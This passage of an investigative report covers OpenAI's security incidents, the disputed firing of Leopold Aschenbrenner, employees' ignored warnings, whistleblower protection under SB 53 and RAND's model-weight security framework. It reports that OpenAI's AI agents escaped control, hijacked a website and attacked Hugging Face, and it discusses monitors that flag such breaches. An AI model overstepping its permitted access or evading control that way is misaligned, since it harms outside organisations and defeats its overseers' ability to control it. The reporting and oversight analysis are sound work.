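OpenAI later published a technical report and let outside researchers investigate. Mission Local reported that the researchers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. The public learned from Reuters about another incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California sued the company in November, alleging that it had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had publicly disclosed only 27.

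The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The court has not yet ruled. The incidents were mostly failures to control AI agents, not thefts by outsiders, but the figures are a reason to doubt that OpenAI's public announcements are complete.

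It is unclear whether the FBI had any role in the Hugging Face case. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the bureau declined to comment.

The listening device incident is the closest match to the 2023 breach. In both cases one person was apparently after conversations about OpenAI's technology, and the company found no sign that anyone had taken customer data. In 2023 OpenAI told neither the FBI nor the press. In 2026 it referred the matter to the FBI, which arrested the engineer nine days after the device was found. The complaint didn't name OpenAI, so the company could have stayed silent, but it confirmed the incident in a statement. It said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

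## Why was Leopold Aschenbrenner fired?

OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. The technology news site The Information broke the story, citing one unnamed person. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company accused both men of leaking, but it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

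Aschenbrenner, who was in his early twenties, was on OpenAI's superalignment team. He had grown up in Germany and graduated from Columbia University as valedictorian at 19. He had also worked for the Future Fund, a charity that Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022.

Aschenbrenner gave his side in June 2024 in an interview of more than four hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. It is by far the most detailed public account of the firing, but it comes from one of the two parties. Patel introduced him as a friend, though he asked whether there was more to the story and raised a possible defence of OpenAI.

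### The memo and the warning

Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of company leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. He didn't say in the interview which weaknesses the memo described or what he wanted OpenAI to do about them.

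A few weeks later, by his account, OpenAI had a "major security incident". This worried him enough to send the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy with him for sending it. He said the directors had "apparently" been pressing the leaders about security, so he seems to have heard this second-hand.

The human resources department (HR) then gave Aschenbrenner an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said someone in HR told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He conceded he probably could have been more diplomatic. He also said managers kept telling him security was their top priority, but did not treat it as one when it required serious money or awkward trade-offs.

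He didn't date the warning or name the directors. The date matters because the board's membership changed almost completely after it fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned. If the memo went out before the firing, it reached directors who were about to fall out with Altman, and executives may have thought it would be used against him.

### The lawyer and the shared document

In April 2024, a lawyer took Aschenbrenner aside for a conversation that he said soon became adversarial. The lawyer asked about his views on AI progress and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human mind can. The lawyer also asked how much security AGI would need, whether the government should be involved, whether Aschenbrenner and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman.

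OpenAI then spoke to some of his colleagues, searched the digital records of his time at the company, and fired him. It found what it called the leak in those records. Aschenbrenner said this was a brainstorming document on the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said employees did this all the time.

Aschenbrenner said he had checked the document for sensitive material before sharing it and had removed a reference to a future computing cluster. It still had a link to some internal slides, but the link did not work for outsiders. He had shared it as an ordinary Google document from his OpenAI account, so he had made little effort to hide it.

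When Aschenbrenner asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line in the document that mentioned planning for AGI by 2027-2028 and the lack of a timetable for preparedness. He considered this public knowledge. He had written the document a couple of months after OpenAI announced the superalignment team in July 2023, and the announcement had given the team four years to solve its main technical problems.

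Four years from July 2023 is mid-2027, so the dates in the document would not have surprised anyone who had read the announcement. But a public deadline for a research project is different from a company's internal plan for when AGI might arrive. The second half of the line may have been more sensitive. If it meant that OpenAI was planning for AGI without setting dates for its safety preparations, it revealed a gap that the company had not announced. Aschenbrenner paraphrased the line, and its exact wording could change how serious the disclosure looks.

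Aschenbrenner said OpenAI also made smaller allegations. One was that he had not been forthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document. He replied that he had spent one day on it more than six months earlier. Another was that he had engaged on policy in ways the company disliked. OpenAI cited an old private message to a colleague and a conversation with someone at a think tank about his view that AGI would become a government project.

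OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner shortly before he would have received his first shares. It still offered him the equity, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed an agreement. Patel said the agreement would have stopped Aschenbrenner from making the kind of statements he was making on the podcast. Aschenbrenner refused to sign and told Patel that "freedom is priceless".

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI has said far less about the firing. Aschenbrenner and The Information's source both say the company gave leaking as the reason. OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked it to comment on the podcast. A month later, its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprint. She also said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its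 work.

In her published remarks, she does not mention the HR warning or the comment about racism, and she neither confirms nor denies that someone at OpenAI told Aschenbrenner he was fired because of the memo. Her silence is only weak evidence for his version, because companies rarely discuss personnel files in public and a detailed reply could have exposed OpenAI to a lawsuit.

Some press coverage oversimplified the disagreement. Morris wrote that OpenAI had denied any connection between the dismissal and the memo, which goes further than Bourgeois's statement about Aschenbrenner's concerns. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into...*, wrote that Aschenbrenner had called an earlier memo the real reason for his dismissal, but in the transcript he calls it "a major reason" and describes the other allegations at some length.

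### Could both be telling the truth?

Aschenbrenner said that when OpenAI fired him, someone there told him the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning." When Patel asked whether this meant sharing the memo with the board, Aschenbrenner said it meant the warning he had received for it.

OpenAI may have decided that sharing the planning document broke its confidentiality rules, but that a first offence deserved only a warning. Aschenbrenner had already received a warning over the memo, which may be why the company dismissed him instead. If so, OpenAI accurately told employees that it had fired him for a leak, but the memo was also a major reason, as Aschenbrenner said.

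Bourgeois's statement fits Aschenbrenner's account only if read narrowly. OpenAI could say that it did not object to his concerns and had warned him only about how he raised them. But most readers would take "did not lead to his separation" to mean that he would have lost his job even if he had never raised them. Aschenbrenner said the company told him the opposite. His account and OpenAI's conflict on whether it would have fired him for the document alone.

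OpenAI and Aschenbrenner also disagree about whether he leaked anything. He could have broken a written confidentiality rule by sharing the document, even if his colleagues all ignored the rule too. If so, it matters whether OpenAI punished anyone else for doing the same. Aschenbrenner said he had discussed the case with a few dozen former colleagues, who all thought the firing was "insane". But they had presumably heard his description of the document, and people who thought he deserved to be fired may have been less inclined to talk to him.

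### When did he join OpenAI?

The Times thought the incident Aschenbrenner described on the podcast was the 2023 intrusion. He said he wrote his memo a few weeks before the incident, so the Times can be right only if he was already working at OpenAI before the intrusion.

Aschenbrenner's exact starting date does not seem to be public. He said OpenAI fired him "right before my cliff". A cliff is the date when a new employee first receives any of the promised shares, usually one year after starting. If his cliff was at one year, and he was just short of it in April 2024, he started no earlier than April 2023 and probably not long after. Patel also said he had spent less than a year at the company.

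A six-month cliff would mean that Aschenbrenner joined in October 2023 or later, but he wrote the planning document around September and shared it from his OpenAI account.

Patel also said that the superalignment team had just started when Aschenbrenner joined. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, but if he had joined that month, he would have been three months short of his vesting cliff when the company fired him. He more likely started in late spring, while OpenAI was still putting the team together.

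He was probably speaking loosely about the mood at OpenAI when he told Patel that AGI was almost a dirty word there in 2023, until people saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. Taken literally, the remark points to an earlier start date. GPT-4 came out in March, so he would have been at the company by the first weeks of the year. But then he would have passed a one-year cliff well before April 2024.

| When | What happened | Basis |
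|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker breaks into the staff forum | The Times |
| April 2023 | Executives tell staff about the break-in | The Times |
| Probably late spring 2023 | Aschenbrenner joins OpenAI | Inferred from his cliff and his team |
| Around September 2023 | He writes the planning document | His account |
| Some time in 2023 | He writes the security memo | His account |
| A few weeks after the memo | A "major security incident"; he sends the memo to board members and receives a warning | His account |
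| April 2024 | OpenAI fires him | Both sides |

### Were there two incidents?

These dates support Bourgeois's statement that OpenAI had dealt with the forum break-in before Aschenbrenner joined. They also make it very unlikely that Aschenbrenner was describing the same incident. If he had written a memo at OpenAI a few weeks before the break-in, he would have been working there by the winter of 2022-23, which contradicts what he said about his cliff. The incident he described probably took place between the summer of 2023 and early 2024.

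According to a footnote in Patel's transcript, an item previously linked at the words "major security incident" was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant. The footnote does not identify the item. If the link was there when the podcast came out in June 2024, it cannot have led to the Times article, which appeared a month later. If somebody added the link after the article appeared, it may well have led there, and the correction would then amount to a denial that he meant the 2023 intrusion. An archived copy of the page from that summer might show when the link was added.

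He may still have meant the intrusion. The published transcript is edited, so he may not have said explicitly that the incident "occurred" after he wrote the memo. He could also have learned important details about the break-in months after joining, and conflated the two events when he told the story. But he gave the order of events clearly, and since the directors already knew about the forum break-in, the need to warn the board makes more sense if something new had just happened.

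Bourgeois objected to Aschenbrenner's description of "this incident", which seemed to imply that OpenAI also believed he had been talking about the break-in, but she may have been answering a reporter who had told her that he was. The Times did not quote the remark in which it thought he had alluded to the breach.

The memo probably did reach the board after the 2023 intrusion, as the Times reported, but Aschenbrenner was probably alluding to a different incident on the podcast. If so, OpenAI had another security incident within about a year of the first, and at least one employee considered it major. The only public evidence for it is a few sentences from Aschenbrenner, who did not explain what had happened or how bad it was.

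### Other possible reasons

OpenAI may have fired Aschenbrenner solely for the leak, as it maintains. Only Aschenbrenner has publicly described the document, and he did not name the three researchers who received it. Sharing it with employees of a competitor would be more serious than sharing it with academics. OpenAI fired Izmailov at the same time over an alleged leak, which suggests that it may have been looking for leakers in general rather than building a case against one critic.

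Some colleagues thought Aschenbrenner was careless with secrets. Several researchers told Goldman about a holiday party at which he supposedly told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, how many GPUs OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard this. Spokespeople for both men denied it, and Goldman reported that the alleged conversation was unrelated to the firing. If true, it would weaken his portrayal of himself as careful about checking what he shared.

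Aschenbrenner's own account gives reason to doubt that the document started the investigation. He said OpenAI found it while going through his files, after a lawyer had questioned him about his loyalty. In *OpenAI #8*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this a "fishing expedition" and argued that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext.

That depends on why the lawyer wanted to talk to him, which Aschenbrenner did not explain. If confidential information had recently reached a journalist, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to question several people and might well have asked about their loyalties. If nothing had leaked, the questions look much more like a search for an excuse to fire him.

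OpenAI may have objected mainly to Aschenbrenner going over his managers' heads. Patel suggested this as the company's best defence, but thought it odd for HR to treat the board almost as an outside party. The board was responsible for keeping OpenAI to its mission, and for that it needed information that executives might prefer to withhold. An employer can reasonably ask staff to take a problem to their managers first, but Aschenbrenner said he had done so weeks earlier. If so, the warning is hard to justify unless it was about something else, such as his tone or the memo's accuracy.

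OpenAI may also have fired Aschenbrenner because it doubted his loyalty to Altman. In November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign and bring Altman back. Aschenbrenner refused, despite what he described as pressure to sign. He told Patel he had come to think the directors should probably go, since they had lost the staff's trust, but that the letter should have asked for an independent board to replace them. Woo and Palazzolo described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. This may be why the lawyer asked what Aschenbrenner had been doing at the time.

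But OpenAI had promoted Aschenbrenner, with Sutskever's warm support, "just a few months before" it fired him. If the promotion came after November, his refusal to sign evidently did not ruin his prospects straight away. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz saw a pattern in how many of the people who had not signed were gone within about six months. That is weak evidence of a purge, because they had other reasons to leave. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever and had not signed either, resigned that May, as Fortune (2024) reported.

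If Aschenbrenner described OpenAI's allegations correctly, his views on policy irritated the company. He had also asked its leaders whether building essential AI infrastructure in partnership with dictatorships was consistent with OpenAI's mission and the national interest. He said it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to tell him that it was going in a different direction and no longer trusted him to follow the company line, but he objected to being accused of a leak instead.

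Mowshowitz also suspected that OpenAI had timed the firing to come before the cliff so that it could use the equity to make Aschenbrenner sign. This is less convincing because OpenAI's exit papers at the time threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned, so the company could have pressured him the same way after the cliff.

Managers may also simply have found Aschenbrenner difficult. One OpenAI researcher told Goldman that he was never afraid to anger his superiors, "to a degree I found alarming", and a former employee called him "a bit abrasive". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then also at OpenAI, liked his readiness to act. Aaronson had proposed a way of marking ChatGPT's text so that people could identify it, but the idea made no progress until Aschenbrenner offered to take responsibility for pushing it. He may have handled the security memo in much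 the same way.

Several of these reasons could have contributed. Managers who already distrusted Aschenbrenner would have been quicker to search his files, and could still have found a real breach of the rules. The most likely explanation is that the document gave OpenAI grounds to discipline him, and the earlier warning led it to fire him rather than impose a lesser penalty. Aschenbrenner's account of what the company told him is specific, and OpenAI has answered it with one general sentence. But his account still rests on his word about a private conversation, and OpenAI's version could be right if the document was more revealing than he said.

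### His essay and his fund

Aschenbrenner was promoting an essay series and an investment firm when he told this story, and an account in which OpenAI had punished him for taking AGI and Chinese spies too seriously was good publicity for both. The podcast came out together with the essays, *Situational Awareness*, which argued that AGI was likely within a few years and that American AI companies were failing to protect their secrets from China. He also used the interview to announce the firm, which was based on the same forecast. Its first backers were Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

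Goldman reported that the firm appeared so quickly that some former colleagues wondered whether Aschenbrenner had been preparing it while still at OpenAI, but she gave no direct evidence that he had. He had reportedly met Patrick Collison in 2021 and got to know Friedman in 2023, so he may not have needed long to raise the money. OpenAI is not known to have cited the fund as a reason for firing him.

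His fund, also called Situational Awareness, bought shares in companies likely to profit from the growth of AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. According to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026), its assets reached $45 billion in July 2026, but many of them were bought with borrowed money. When chip stocks fell that month, lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell its leveraged stock positions to the investment firm Citadel at a discount, leaving it with about $10 billion.

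Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* that Aschenbrenner made a new $400 million bet within days. By November, Aschenbrenner was considering a relaunch with borrowed money, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

He also has ties to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, reported that Aschenbrenner's fund was trying to sell a stake in Anthropic during the July crisis. That same week he was about to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. They had worked together at the Future Fund. These ties are a reason to be cautious about what he now says about OpenAI, but the fund invested in Anthropic after the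 2024 interview.

Neither the fund's losses nor its earlier gains have any bearing on whether he told the truth about his dismissal. He refused nearly a million dollars in equity to keep the right to speak, which counts somewhat in his favour. It would count for more if it were clear that he had refused before he had backers for his fund. OpenAI had an obvious interest in denying that it had punished an employee for warning the board.

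### Records that could settle it

The most useful record would be any messages OpenAI's managers exchanged when they decided to fire Aschenbrenner. If a manager wrote that the leak alone deserved a warning, and that he should be fired only because he already had one, that would confirm his account. If a manager recommended firing him for the leak alone, before anyone mentioned the memo, that would support OpenAI. The formal termination letter would be less helpful, because companies write such letters with a possible lawsuit in mind.

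Aschenbrenner said the HR warning was for sharing the memo. The text of the warning would show what OpenAI thought he had done wrong. If it forbade him to contact directors without permission, the company was restricting what its board could learn about security. The warning would look more reasonable if it concerned insulting language or factual errors.

The planning document would show whether the line about 2027-2028 revealed more than the superalignment announcement had, and Google's sharing records would show who received it. OpenAI would also have to show how it had treated other employees who sent safety ideas to outsiders. If it dismissed Izmailov for a similar disclosure and he had no previous warning, it probably would have dismissed Aschenbrenner even without the memo.

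The directors who received the memo could answer some of these questions without any documents. They would know when it arrived, which incident prompted it and how the executives reacted when the directors asked about security.

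## What became of other employees' warnings about security?

Other OpenAI employees shared Aschenbrenner's view that the company's security was poor. Some complained to its leaders before he joined, and others after he left. One former colleague told the Senate that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4. Executives are known to have rejected one warning, but it is unclear what they did about most of the others.

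### Complaints from before ChatGPT

Staff were raising concerns about security even before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, according to the five people in the Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. They said employees had gone to OpenAI's top leaders and board, arguing that weak controls made it fairly easy for outsiders, including foreign governments, to learn sensitive details of the company's technology. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

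If OpenAI's leaders heard this argument before ChatGPT's release, they heard it only months before the 2023 intrusion, in which a hacker took the kind of information these employees worried about. But the complaints went on for years, and the one about foreign governments is undated, so the intrusion may have prompted it.

Reuters asked OpenAI about the complaints and the view that managers had not acted on them. Elana Widmann, a spokesperson, replied that OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invested heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. She said the company's recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job", but her reply did not address what became of any particular complaint.

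Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, attributed the problem to competition. He wrote on X that AI leaders could not give up speed for security, and that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure". His remark was about industry leaders in general, so it is weak evidence about any decision at OpenAI. But he made it under his own name, unlike the five people who spoke to Reuters.

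In August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Sottiaux was a senior product executive who had taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. The timing suggests that a public embarrassment had more effect than years of private complaints, although OpenAI had been adding some controls since at least 2024.

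Nobody has published a count of the warnings that OpenAI heeded. An engineer who reports a flaw and sees it quickly fixed has no reason to call a journalist, while one whose managers dismissed the report may well do so after leaving. Former employees may also have quarrelled with the company over other things, and may remember the warnings it rejected better than the ones it acted on. The Reuters report is therefore good evidence that several people complained and were dissatisfied, but not of how OpenAI usually responded.

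### The price of speaking after leaving

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a contract with a non-disparagement clause, a promise to say nothing critical of the company. Much of their pay was in equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign. He said the paperwork and his exchanges with the company made it clear that he would lose his vested equity, the part he had already earned, if he did not sign within 60 days.

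The contract's confidentiality terms covered the contract itself, so people who signed it could not explain their silence. OpenAI could also bar former employees from the annual events where they could sell their equity, so even those who kept their equity had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Kokotajlo stood to lose equity he already had, so in one respect his position was worse than Aschenbrenner's. Aschenbrenner had not yet received any equity, so OpenAI was offering him something new in exchange for his signature.

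After journalists exposed the terms in May 2024, Sam Altman acknowledged part of the problem and promised to fix it. At first the only remedy was an invitation to contact him privately, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus*. OpenAI then told former employees that it did not intend to enforce the clauses. Mowshowitz objected that this was very different from revoking them.

### The right to warn

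On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the technology's risks. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. For example, a company that guarded its model weights poorly in 2024 was not necessarily breaking any law, so an employee who reported it might have had no legal protection.

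They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted companies to support open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets. Most contentiously, they asked companies not to punish employees who made confidential information about risks public after other methods had failed. Where no adequate anonymous process existed, the signers said, employees should be free to go straight to the public.

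Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was proud of its record on safety and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". In the statement as Mowshowitz quoted it, she did not accept or reject any of the requests.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, answered the signers. He agreed that whistleblower protections were sensible, but thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He said AI companies had long let employees publicly discuss catastrophic risks on the understanding that they would keep confidential information to themselves. He said breaking this understanding would damage trust.

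Achiam's objection is especially strong for security, because an employee who publishes a flaw to get it fixed also shows thieves where to look. The signers said that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, but they let each employee judge what was necessary. However, Achiam's alternative of discussing risks without any confidential material would rule out most useful warnings about security, because the details that make them credible are usually secret.

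The signers gave few examples of their own, a criticism that Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made on the day the letter appeared. They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking, so they could hardly be expected to reveal everything, but readers could not judge how serious their concerns were. One signer became more specific three months later.

### William Saunders's testimony

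William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and had worked on the superalignment team, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said there had been "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced AI systems, including GPT-4.

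Access controls are software-enforced rules for who may open or copy a file. A company may require two people to approve every copy of a model's weights, but this is useless if an engineer can bypass the software that checks for approval. According to Saunders, OpenAI's protection depended partly on the honesty of hundreds of people. If so, a spy agency would have needed only to recruit one of them or take over one of their accounts.

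Saunders's claim is the most serious made publicly about the security of OpenAI's weights in that period. The hacker in the 2023 intrusion reportedly did not reach the systems that held the models, but if Saunders was right, many employees could have reached them.

His testimony has advantages over the anonymous accounts, since he gave his name, had worked at the company for years, and could have been prosecuted for knowingly lying to Congress. But he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence, and he was asking for regulation, so he had a reason to stress the company's failings. He did not describe the vulnerabilities, say when they existed, or claim that anyone had used them.

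Saunders also did not say whether he had reported the vulnerabilities to anyone at OpenAI, so his testimony is better evidence about the company's defences than about how it treated warnings. The phrase "long periods" suggests that someone eventually closed the gaps, perhaps because an employee had pointed them out.

OpenAI had published a description of its research security that June, which said that more than one person had to approve access to model weights. Saunders was describing the time before he left, so OpenAI's account could have been accurate by the time he testified. He told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

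### The emails about testing

In 2026 two employees emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report published in Business Standard. The employees said the company added no security measures.

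Months after the emails, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. The Times reported that executives had considered the warning and decided that the schedule was more important, though it also wrote that the company had ignored the employees.

The Times saw the messages, so this exchange is better documented than any other warning in this history. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is less certain because it comes from the workers. The Straits Times (2026) carried the same report. According to an AI-generated summary on its page, OpenAI said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

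Better monitoring might well have helped. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI said in late October that when it replayed the events of the Hugging Face breach, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is an easier test than a live attack, because people who build monitors afterwards know what kind of behaviour to look for. The result still suggests that the employees had identified a weakness that OpenAI could have reduced.

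OpenAI was slow to mention the warnings to Congress. On 31 August it replied to a letter from Representative Greg Casar about the Hugging Face attack. Casar and nineteen other House Democrats later complained that the reply had left out the two employees' warnings, Constantin reported.

These employees worried about what a model might do during a test, while Aschenbrenner worried that someone might steal one. Acting on either kind of warning would have required OpenAI to spend time or money on a danger that had not yet done any obvious harm. Managers can see the drawbacks of a late release more easily than the benefit of preventing an attack.

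### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI fired three more safety researchers around the beginning of October 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons.

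Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the attack independently. Korbak said the company told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that he made every effort to follow them. Balesni was working with people at other companies to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so humans could check it for signs of misbehaviour. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, checked with his managers, and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

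Wang described a different accusation, which concerned a sensitive email. She said an executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not, and the account's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own. She said she had opened the email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI reportedly also checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically. An employer can legitimately worry about this setting, because it can no longer check what an employee sent. But many people use the setting for privacy, and using it does not show that anyone sent a secret. The researchers said they never shared confidential information outside the company.

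OpenAI has denied that the dismissals were retaliation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. Balesni said he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

The case resembles Aschenbrenner's. In both, OpenAI accused safety researchers of mishandling information and gave the public almost no details. The researchers replied that they had followed normal practice and that the company's real reason for punishing them was their work on safety. Both disputes centred on contacts with outside researchers, and the public cannot see what the employees shared.

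But Aschenbrenner had warned the board about foreign spies, and he said OpenAI told him the warning was why he was fired rather than given a lesser penalty. None of the three has described writing a similar memo about security, or said that OpenAI mentioned an earlier complaint when it fired them. Korbak's account is about how he did a job the company had given him, and Wang's is about an email account. Their dismissals are a reason to ask how OpenAI treats critics, but weak evidence that it punishes employees for warning about theft.

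The dismissals may still discourage such warnings, because an employee who doesn't know why OpenAI dismissed a colleague may decide it is safest to report nothing. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information.

### When is a warning a leak?

A warning and a leak can contain the same words, so a company has to look first at who received the information. If an employee writes that anyone can copy a model from a particular server, the head of security can use the message to fix the flaw, but a spy can use it to steal the model.

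A security memo to the directors stays inside the company, so it is not a leak in any ordinary sense, even if managers object to its tone.

The content of a warning matters more when it goes to someone outside the company. An employee can often explain that a system is vulnerable without giving its address or describing how to break in. Leaving out those details is evidence of care, as is choosing a recipient who already has a duty of confidentiality. If the warning includes secrets unrelated to the danger, the company has better grounds for calling it a leak.

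As in Aschenbrenner's case, it also matters how the company treated colleagues who shared similar material but had never complained. The executives an employee has criticised should not make that comparison. Independent directors or an outside law firm would be better suited to it, provided they could see the original documents and interview both sides.

An employee's motive is a poor test of whether a security warning is correct. Someone who resents a manager, wants publicity or hopes to start a rival business may still have found a real flaw, and a company that dismisses the warning because of who wrote it leaves the flaw for others to exploit.

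Clear rules would prevent some of these disputes. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Such rules would also protect the company, because it could point to the one an employee had broken.

### What the law now protects

California's SB 53 also gives some AI employees protection that Aschenbrenner and Saunders did not have. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the largest models cannot retaliate against them for reporting certain dangers to certain people, or use a contract or company policy to stop these reports.

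The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The second condition may be more useful for reporting security problems, because large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. An employee who reports that OpenAI is ignoring its published safeguards for weights would therefore be reporting a violation.

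| Who receives the warning | Does SB 53 protect the employee? |
|---|---|
| A manager with authority over the employee | Yes |
| Another safety employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem | Yes |
| The California attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| A company director | Probably, as a person with authority over the employee |
| An outside evaluator, such as METR | No |
| A journalist or the public | No |

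The law gives weaker protection to employees who warn about the security of algorithmic insights. The framework has to cover weights, so an employee who complains that too many people can read about training methods may not be reporting any violation. The employee would struggle to show that such a weakness posed a specific danger to the public. These provisions also don't cover engineers with no responsibility for safety incidents. Those engineers would have to rely on older California law, which protects people who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or their superiors.

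Large developers must also give safety employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors should therefore learn of a serious warning even if the employee's managers would rather they did not.

An employee who sues has to show that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. If a case like Aschenbrenner's arose today and the memo qualified for protection, OpenAI would have to show that it would have fired him for the shared document alone.

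Since 2016, federal law has allowed people to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law, without being liable under trade secret law. This is safer for an employee than publishing the details, but it does not help if the security weakness they have found breaks no law.

These laws would do little to help Korbak if OpenAI fired him only for how he communicated with METR, because SB 53's list does not include outside evaluators. Balesni's discussions with directors and executives are more likely to qualify for protection, but only if he told them about a danger or violation that the law covers and OpenAI punished him for it.

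## What would it take to keep model weights from a state?

Aschenbrenner thought OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights, and Saunders said hundreds of its engineers could have taken GPT-4. Whether a company's defences are adequate depends on which attackers they have to stop. RAND's 2024 report on weights, the usual standard, ranks attackers by capability and lists the defences that would probably stop those at each level.

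### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods on real targets.

The methods fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code on a company's machines, misusing someone's login details, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing it. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI, including distillation. The other four are eavesdropping and reaching supposedly isolated networks, getting physical access to equipment, tampering with the products and services a company buys, and bribing, pressuring or planting people.

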